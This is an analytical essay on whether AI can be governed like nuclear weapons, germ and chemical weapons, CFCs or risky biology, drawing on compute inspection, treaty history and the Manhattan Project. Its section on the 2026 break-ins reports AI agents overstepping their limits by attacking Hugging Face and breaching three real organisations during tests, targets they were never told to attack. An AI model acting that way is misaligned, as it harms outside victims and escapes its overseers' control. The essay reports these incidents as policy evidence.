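However, a chip's role in the process is more like a centrifuge's than uranium's. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, but concede that the comparison is inexact, because training takes place on the chips and the material they process is data. Inspectors who know how many centrifuges a state has can work out how fast it could enrich uranium, but they still have to check what it is producing.

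A calculation shows what the checking would involve. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The amount of calculation in a training run is

number of chips × calculations per second × time.

A data-centre chip like the one Nvidia introduced in 2022 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and might average 40% of that during training. Reaching the limit of 10^26 calculations would take roughly 29,000 such chips for 100 days. The same chips could spend those 100 days answering customers' questions instead, and 2,900 chips could reach the limit in 1,000 days. An inspector who only counted chips would not know that the larger group was being used innocently or that the smaller one was slowly breaking the limit.

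Inspectors can tell how uranium has been processed from its enrichment and the particles it leaves behind. Chips carry no such evidence of how they have been used, so someone has to create a record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "auditable compute receipts", licensing logs and chips whose location inspectors can verify. Inspectors would then depend on records that the chip's owner could try to falsify. Chips missing from official records are also harder to find than uranium, because they aren't radioactive and detectors at a port can't pick them up. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

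Smuggling alone doesn't defeat the proposal. People evade nuclear controls too, but the controls can still make a bomb slower and more expensive to build. A few hundred smuggled chips would be far short of the 29,000 in the example. Smuggling matters more if it happens on a large scale or if dangerous systems need few chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the amount of compute determines what a model can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. But yield also depends heavily on the bomb's design. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb produced a larger explosion from about 6 kg of plutonium in a better design. Better algorithms similarly let an AI developer get more from the same chips. However, any bomb design needs a minimum amount of material for a chain reaction, so 8 kg of plutonium remains a sensible figure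 for inspectors to use. Nobody has found a comparable minimum amount of compute for AI.

Suppose the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year. A model that took 29,000 chips would take about 1,100 after three years, which many companies and universities could assemble. The agency would have to lower its limit and inspect many more sites, or accept that the ability had spread and concentrate on newer, more powerful models. Belfield acknowledges this limitation of his proposal, along with smuggling and the chance that states will build their own chip industries. Such an agency could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give people time to prepare, but it couldn't keep the ability scarce indefinitely in the way the IAEA has helped keep plutonium scarce.

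The result of the test depends on the agency's job. If the job is to track the largest training runs, chips are similar enough to fissile material and centrifuges to make inspection worth designing. In a study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker concludes that verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. If the job is to stop the spread of models whose weights are public, the analogy fails because anyone can copy the files. The success of inspections would also depend on whether states were willing to act on the findings, which has been a weakness of the nuclear regime.

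Chemical weapons inspection may be a better model for some of this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends it because the inspectors focus on ingredients, many of which private companies use in ordinary products. An AI company with a building full of chips is more like those companies than like a state-run enrichment plant.

The other difficulty is time. Governments took decades to build the nuclear regime, and Belfield expects that institutions for AI could also take "years or decades". LaRoche and Panda argued in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (October 2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. The IAEA's method supports that order, because its inspectors start from each state's records of its nuclear material. A government that doesn't know who owns the large clusters of chips on its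 territory would have no such records to give inspectors.

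## Test the claim that dangerous technologies get controlled

Optimists often argue that people have always brought dangerous technologies under control in the end, and will do the same with AI. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that past disruptions "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. Those diseases, together with war and enslavement, killed most of the native population of the Americas. Societies can absorb a change that is catastrophic for many of the people it affects, so the optimists' claim needs a stricter test. For each technology, we can ask what people agreed to, how they checked compliance, and what happened.

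### Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than Kennedy feared

The best-known forecast of nuclear spread comes from Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*. Asked about the stalled talks on banning nuclear tests, Kennedy said that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of four" by 1970, according to the version in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*. He expected 15 or 20 by 1975, according to a summary on the history site Realtime1960s.

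Six states probably had nuclear weapons in 1970, after China and Israel had joined the first four, and India tested a device in 1974. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, counts nine nuclear-armed states today, which hold about 12,187 warheads. In a RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts ten states that have ever acquired the bomb, out of dozens that could have. The tenth, South Africa, dismantled its weapons.

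Kennedy's forecast included the condition "unless we are successful", which people who cite it as a false alarm usually leave out. Five months after he made it, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on nuclear spread, followed in 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Inspectors check the nuclear material of the states without weapons. The treaty now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

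The treaty is only part of the reason more countries didn't build a bomb. Many that could have built one relied on American or Soviet protection instead, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that governments adopted the controls they could all accept rather than the most reliable ones.

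Inspectors did their job in North Korea, but other governments never found a response that worked. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Other governments tried threats and then a deal that froze its reactor. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy.

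The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got around the controls by trading in designs and parts. He had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch company where he worked in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also bought drawings of a bomb but never came close to building one, because it couldn't enrich the uranium. It gave up its weapons program in 2003, after Western governments intercepted a shipment of its centrifuge parts.

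The treaty is now in difficulty. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The American delegation wanted the final document to fault Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the failure as the latest sign of a system under strain. The treaty's obligations remain in force without a conference document, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors may well consider the attacks on Iran's inspected sites.

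### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three sponsors, and within about two years it was expanding its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and many foreign experts believed this explanation. A senior scientist who defected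 in 1989 revealed the programme's scale, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

No state is known to have made a large biological attack since the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972, but the convention may not be the reason. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people, and countries with nuclear weapons had a more dependable threat. Partly for these reasons, the United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. A ban is much easier to accept when the weapon isn't very useful, whereas many governments and companies expect AI to be extremely useful.

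Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats, because the same equipment can make weapons or vaccines, and would expose the secrets of honest drug companies. AI companies could make both arguments about inspectors in their data centres. Klyman and Piliero therefore look to domestic controls. They suggest treating the riskiest AI laboratories like those that handle lethal pathogens, with one agency to authorise them and a separate one able to shut them down.

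The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors also visit industrial plants that handle the ingredients. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

Syria shows how much inspectors can do and where they fail. It had not yet joined the convention in August 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand. Western governments blamed the Syrian army. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined within weeks and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed attempts to extend the investigators'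 mandate.

The Syrian operation probably saved many lives by removing most of a large arsenal from a country at war, but what remained was still enough to attack a town. Chemical disarmament can be useful when it is 95% complete, because the remaining nerve agent can kill far fewer people. Deleting 95% of the copies of a dangerous AI model would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with one copy can make more.

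### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of these agreements. Governments first agreed to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that Molina and Rowland had warned about, by the end of the 1990s, and later agreed to end production altogether. Members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries extra time and money. Every UN member has joined, and the world has stopped making nearly all the gases the original treaty covered.

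Governments report their own production of banned gases, but scientists can also check the total by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. There is no similar way to measure the total amount of secret AI training from outside.

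CFCs were also relatively easy to give up. A few large chemical companies made most of them and could sell the replacements too. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed limits for years but began supporting them in 1986. The replacements cost more, but refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Some replacements weren't ready when governments signed the treaty, and companies developed them because they expected the limits to create a market.

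Limits on AI might create a market for safer systems in the same way. Someone who says no substitute for superintelligence exists could be repeating the mistake that chemical companies made about CFCs in the early 1980s. But people wanted CFCs for cooling, and the damage to the ozone layer was a side effect that chemists could avoid. Customers will pay for AI that can plan and carry out long tasks unsupervised, and that ability is also much of what could make a system hard to control. A chemist may be well served by a narrow AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, but such a model doesn't help a company that wants to replace a whole office of workers.

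### Scientists who stopped before anyone was harmed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria could escape and give people cancer. A committee of scientists asked for a worldwide pause in certain experiments. Vermeer cites Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the effort, as saying that every academic and industrial laboratory observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for the riskier ones and bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US government made similar rules a condition of its research funding. The cancers never appeared, and officials later relaxed the rules.

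Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop voluntarily, but not that stopping prevented a disaster, because the experiments may have been harmless all along. Scientists also gave up little by waiting, because the field was small and there was hardly any biotechnology industry. The Soviet delegation joined the consensus and spoke of "an undivided scientific community" while its government was already preparing to use the same techniques in its secret weapons programme.

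The next such norm was broken. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR arrived, scientists called for a halt to editing embryos that would become babies. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had done it, in violation of his country's regulations, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Vermeer calls this a failure of governance, especially since other researchers knew and didn't stop him. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists the editing and cloning of humans as successes, because hardly any country pursues them even though nobody negotiated a treaty. Both descriptions are accurate, since the norm kept the practice rare but didn't eliminate it. For AI, the difference between rare and nonexistent could be decisive.

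The newest case is mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would have all of its molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops. The scientists, several of whom had been working towards mirror cells, thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to create them and funders not to pay for the work.

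This is restraint before any harm has occurred, based only on a theoretical argument, which is what people who fear superintelligence are asking for. The scientists could also say exactly where to stop. Individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs, and chemists can produce them without making a living mirror cell. Few people would lose money if nobody ever made the cell. AI developers have not agreed on where to stop, and the companies closest to any plausible stopping point have invested the most in going past it. The warning about mirror life is also less than two years old, so hardly anyone with a strong reason to ignore it has tested it.

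### Technologies that societies turned down

Grace argues that restraint like the biologists' is common. Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed down or forgone also includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people think. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

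Her group, AI Impacts, has studied a few cases in detail. It looks for what AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes as situations where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports on three:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.
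- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Deliberate infection in vaccine trials.** Infecting volunteers with covid might have brought vaccines more than a month earlier, but no company tried it until several vaccines already had approval.

These sums are large enough to show that financial incentives don't always determine whether a technology is pursued. But AI Impacts sees a serious weakness in its evidence, because the people who would have gained were often not the people who decided. A faster vaccine would have saved the public an enormous amount but earned its maker little extra, and nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate. AI companies expect to keep much of what their systems earn, so they have a stronger incentive to proceed than anyone in these cases.

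In the three cases, restraint also sustained itself in two ways. First, regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but hardly ever for refusing something that would have gone well, so they tend to refuse. Second, a technology that people can't use improves slowly. American power companies ordered hardly any new reactors for decades after the late 1970s, so engineers had little chance to learn to build them more cheaply. The first requires a regulator with the power to refuse, which AI mostly lacks. The second might not work for AI, because a company can improve a dangerous system in its own laboratory without releasing it. A system can also do harm without being released, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

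The list is biased in both directions. It overrepresents restraint because Grace and her colleagues went looking for examples of it, but it may also leave out many examples because people rarely notice a technology that nobody built.

### What the successes had in common

Four features recur in the better outcomes: few people could make the technology, outsiders could see the inputs or the results, people lost little by giving it up because there was a substitute, and the important parties feared the same thing.

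| Technology | Few makers | Visible inputs or effects | Substitute | Shared fear | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | An ally's protection | Yes | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Other weapons | Partly | Huge secret programme, no known large attack |
| Chemical weapons | No | Partly | Other weapons | Partly | Declared stocks gone, some attacks |
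| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost completely phased out |
| Combined DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | Waiting was cheap | Yes | Pause held |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Partly | Yes | Yes, so far | Too early to tell |
| Most advanced AI | Yes, for now | Chips yes, weights no | For some uses | No | – |

Six cases can't prove which of the four features mattered most, and someone else might fill in a few cells differently. Still, AI clearly has the first feature only at the frontier. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, which is encouraging. But they also noted that anyone could download models just one generation behind the best. AI has half of the second feature and a little of the third. It lacks the fourth, because prominent researchers still disagree about whether the worst danger is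 real.

Arithmetic shows why the number of makers matters so much. Suppose that each maker has a probability p of breaking an agreed limit in any year, independently of the others. Then

P(no breach) = (1 − p)^(makers × years).

If each maker has a 1% chance of breaching the agreement in any year, three makers have a 74% chance of getting through ten years without a breach, and thirty makers have a 5% chance. An agreement that would probably last ten years among three companies would therefore almost certainly fail among thirty, even if each company were just as reliable.

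Failures of control have not always led to disaster. South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs after most of the world had decided against further spread, and there has been no nuclear war. AI Impacts points out that the danger from earlier technologies mostly grew with how much people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten everyone. If so, controls that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still not be good enough. This argument is a better reply to the optimists than a list of failures, because it applies even if we accept their reading of the history. It is much weaker for AI-assisted crime or job losses, where each additional system adds some harm and imperfect control would do a lot of good.

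Vermeer addresses the same question by comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks how dangerous each was, whether it was dual-use, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether there were physical assets to control. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can track, he thinks parts of the nuclear model could work. If it carries little risk, industry bodies could set the standards, as they did for the internet. If it is dangerous and cheap, he recommends the geneticists' approach, in which trusted scientific institutions build agreement on norms.

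Vermeer's cautionary example is encryption. For decades the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software. Determined foreigners got it anyway, and American companies lost sales. Developers also built a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into common standards, and security researchers were still finding vulnerabilities from that practice in 2023. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends on controlling software or model weights.

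The same ability can pass from one of Vermeer's three futures to another. A dangerous new AI model may be expensive when a leading company first trains it and cheap a few years later. Nuclear-style controls could help while it is expensive. After that, Vermeer's advice leaves us with scientific norms, which did not stop one determined person from creating the gene-edited babies.

### Whether control needs a Hiroshima

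A common explanation for the lack of firm controls on AI is that nothing terrible has happened yet. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope AI governance won't need a similar catastrophe. Vermeer thinks a pause in AI development is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the danger, and that an incident could change this. He notes that the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter failed immediately, and that many who signed the letter ignored the pause too.

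Röhrlich calls the story that Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb "too simple". The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded twelve years after the bombing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed twenty-three years after it. The bombing's first effect on Stalin was to make him speed up the Soviet programme within weeks. A disaster also shows governments what a weapon can do, so a spectacular AI attack might convince some that they need limits and others that they need the same system.

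Elsewhere the record is mixed:

- **Control without a disaster.** The DNA pause and the warning about mirror bacteria came before any harm. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.
- **Control after a near miss.** The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962 without nuclear use. The following summer Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed on the partial test ban.
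- **Quick control after a disaster.** Within five months of the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents.
- **Slow control after a disaster.** Armies killed tens of thousands of people with gas in the First World War. Governments banned its use in war in 1925, and agreed on a ban with inspectors only in 1993.

So dangerous technologies can be controlled without a disaster like Hiroshima, but the cases where that happened involved modest sums of money or little military value. When companies or armies had a lot to lose from limits, they mostly accepted them only after a scare, and AI belongs with those cases.

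Nobody can predict what lesson the public will draw from a disaster, either. AI Impacts notes that Chernobyl was a strong argument for building reactors responsibly, but that many people took it as an argument for having none. Opponents of nuclear power still cite such accidents decades later. The accidents may have caused their opposition, or they may just be the most memorable examples to cite.

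Waiting for a disaster is a reasonable plan only if people can respond afterward. Hiroshima left the rest of the world intact, and an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people would leave governments time to act before a larger one. But a loss of control over superintelligence might leave them no time to act.

### The 2026 break-ins

The closest thing to a warning shot for AI came in the summer of 2026. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In both cases, AI systems attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack, something many sceptics had called science fiction.

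The companies reacted first. OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most capable models and shelved the release of a new one, according to Reuters' September report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also asked for binding national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This resembles DuPont's change of position in 1986, except that DuPont had a safer product to sell.

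Governments have done less. A US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The British government's 7 September update on its AI plans listed no bill on the most advanced systems. In the European Union, a law postponing duties for high-risk AI took effect two weeks after the attack, though lawmakers had prepared it long before.

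On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit explained in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

Three months is too short to expect a treaty, and a reporting measure also came first after Chernobyl. But so far the break-ins have not had the effect that Hiroshima, or even the Cuban missile crisis, had. Nobody died, the victims repaired the damage, and each company could point to a faulty test that it promised to fix. Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed for several days that they might be about to lose their countries, and no head of government has had that experience with AI.

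The accord provides for an outside check, which the Biological Weapons Convention has never had. But a company can refuse the auditor without breaking any law, and North Korea and Syria did much more than that to obstruct inspectors whose authority came from a treaty.

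## Test arguments from the Manhattan Project and the arms race

A voluntary agreement is weakest when those who signed it think they are in a race. The best-known technology race was for the atomic bomb, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Those who want the United States to be the first to build advanced AI say that the Manhattan Project won a race democracies had to win. Those who fear AI say that frightened, well-meaning people hurried to create a danger we still live with. Both arguments rest on a few episodes between 1933 and 1946.

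### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, read that the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard wondered whether Rutherford was wrong, and soon thought of the chain reaction on which the bomb depends. He had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic war, so he could see that his idea might lead to weapons. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty.

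Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's efforts to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and warns that nobody had independently vetted them. It isn't clear whether Szilard wanted his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to hide the idea or to interest the military, but the patent did neither.

In January 1939 physicists learned that German chemists had split uranium. Szilard hoped to ask the few people who might think of a chain reaction to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had each thought of it independently. In March Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller met in New York to decide whether to publish their own results. Fermi wanted to publish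 but accepted the majority's decision not to. Joliot-Curie, in Paris, declined to keep quiet, and his team published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission and set up a project. According to MIRI, Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

Some findings stayed secret despite this refusal, which pessimists can take as proof that one holdout is enough to defeat secrecy. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite works well in a reactor, and another physicist to hold back a letter on what we now call plutonium. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water instead. Most of it came from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

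Even this success may have changed little. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals. MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

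AI researchers would find such an agreement harder to reach. Szilard had to persuade a small circle of physicists, many of whom knew each other. AI Impacts found nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues in one year. AI researchers might also disagree about what caution requires, as Fermi and Szilard did. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and take precautions. Ord has heard the same confusion in debates about AI, where some researchers call it conservative to expect slow progress and others to prepare for fast progress.

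### What spies took from Los Alamos

Once the US government took over, it could enforce secrecy instead of asking for it. It put the main bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert, under military guard. Soviet agents still obtained about 10,000 pages of documents, by one Soviet estimate. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research, at about the time American scientists first saw the findings. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, handed over detailed designs for the plutonium bomb.

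Historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb program by one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, so without the spies the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years.

Ord's lesson for AI is that developers can't leave safety research until they have nearly built a powerful system. This lesson depends on how fast secrets leak. Key ideas from the British and American atomic bomb projects reached the Soviets between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A laboratory that hoped to use a year's lead for safety work might find that its rival was only two months behind.

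Ord considers the objection that only the Soviets spied this well, and that they had unusual help. Many educated people in the West sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union was an ally at the time, so passing secrets to it felt less like treason. He thinks the objection has some merit but still expects spying to work in future. Theft could matter even more for AI, because stolen weights are already a working model.

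The Manhattan Project's most valuable secret may have been that an atomic bomb was possible. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might never work, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. An AI company reveals the same kind of information whenever it shows what a new model can do, even if it publishes nothing about how the model works.

### The race against a German bomb

The Allied scientists' main motive was fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In August 1939, Szilard persuaded Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt of this danger. The following year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. They urged the British government to start at once, arguing that the best reply to a German bomb was a similar one.

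By 1942 Germany had mostly given up on building an atomic bomb, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States accelerated its own programme that same year. In September it put General Leslie Groves in charge, and over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much on the programme as in the previous three.

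The British and Americans didn't learn that Germany was nowhere near a bomb until November 1944, when American investigators following the troops found papers in Strasbourg that showed it. They hadn't known earlier partly because they had hardly tried to find out. Ord is puzzled that they went to such trouble to sabotage German heavy water but did so little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings in June 1944.

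Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany no longer posed a nuclear threat, but hardly anyone followed him and the work went on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had only a small nuclear project.

By then the project had other purposes. Many officials hoped to avoid an invasion of Japan, and some wanted to impress the Soviet Union. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, also told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Using the bomb would not recover the money, and Ord calls the expense a terrible reason for using it.

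*Are you really in a race?* draws the pessimists' lesson from this episode and from the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Americans believed the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, and hurried to catch up. But in 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided against a large build-up. The essay argues that in both cases able and well-meaning people sped up a dangerous technology to beat a rival who wasn't racing.

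Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and partly so even given what we know now. Germany had started early and had the money, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. In April 1942, its physicists also got an experimental reactor to produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did.

Better information might not have calmed both sides. Some American scientists might have stopped if they had known that Germany had given up, but if the Germans had known the size of the American effort, they would very likely have expanded their own. Formal models of AI races raise a similar worry about rivals sharing information. But ignorance can also speed up weapons work. From late 1942, some American physicists feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material, and they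 began working out how to make such a poison themselves.

Einstein later said that he would have "done nothing" had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, and War on the Rocks reports that he called signing the letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret. He may have blamed himself too much. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but its immediate result was a committee that achieved little. That committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the work, according to MIRI's summary of Grace's study. The decisive push came from Britain, after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and found that the committee's head had filed away the British findings without showing them to his scientists.

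The episode therefore doesn't show that racing is always a mistake. A government can reasonably start a race because of a well-founded fear, but it needs good intelligence about its rival and a way to stop if the fear turns out to be wrong, both of which the Allies lacked.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the atmosphere couldn't ignite.

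The best-known version is a report by Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller, dated April 1946, nine months after the first test. A fire spreads only if the burning material releases energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained.

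Any value above 1 means the fire dies out. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen was much more reactive than it probably was, and the factor still never fell below about 1.6. It got that low only at temperatures far higher than any bomb then planned could reach, and at those temperatures another source of energy loss, which they had left out, would have raised it. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

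The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Physicists who did the work have rejected this account. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in an interview quoted in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* that he was completely certain the test wouldn't destroy the earth and didn't even think about the danger during it. The calculation gives only a safety factor, not a probability, so it's hard to see how anyone could have got three in a million from it.

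Compton's figure of three in a million is still worth considering as a limit. Someone who would stop a project at that risk must think the loss more than 300,000 times as large as the gain. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, over a thousand times Compton's supposed limit. Their forecast covered all AI over most of a century, while his limit was for one project, but no plausible adjustment for time closes a gap that large.

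Ord admires the physicists for checking, but he isn't satisfied with how they did it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to work. He also points to the same laboratory's mistake over the 1954 Castle Bravo test. He argues that we should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the atmosphere calculation, and that it's hard to be that confident in people who later made such an error.

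The chance of an error matters because it can be much larger than the risk that someone calculates:

P(disaster) = P(calculation right) × P(disaster, if right) + P(calculation wrong) × P(disaster, if wrong).

Suppose the calculated risk is three in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about thirteen in a million, mostly from the possible mistake. Ord suggests that a second team could have done the work independently and a "red team" could have argued against going ahead.

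*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists on the grounds that some of the best minds of their generation did the calculation and reviewed it together. There is also a reply to the comparison with Castle Bravo. Its designers were trying to predict the size of an explosion, so one missing reaction ruined the prediction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to show that a fire couldn't spread even on assumptions that strongly favoured its spread, which left much more room for error.

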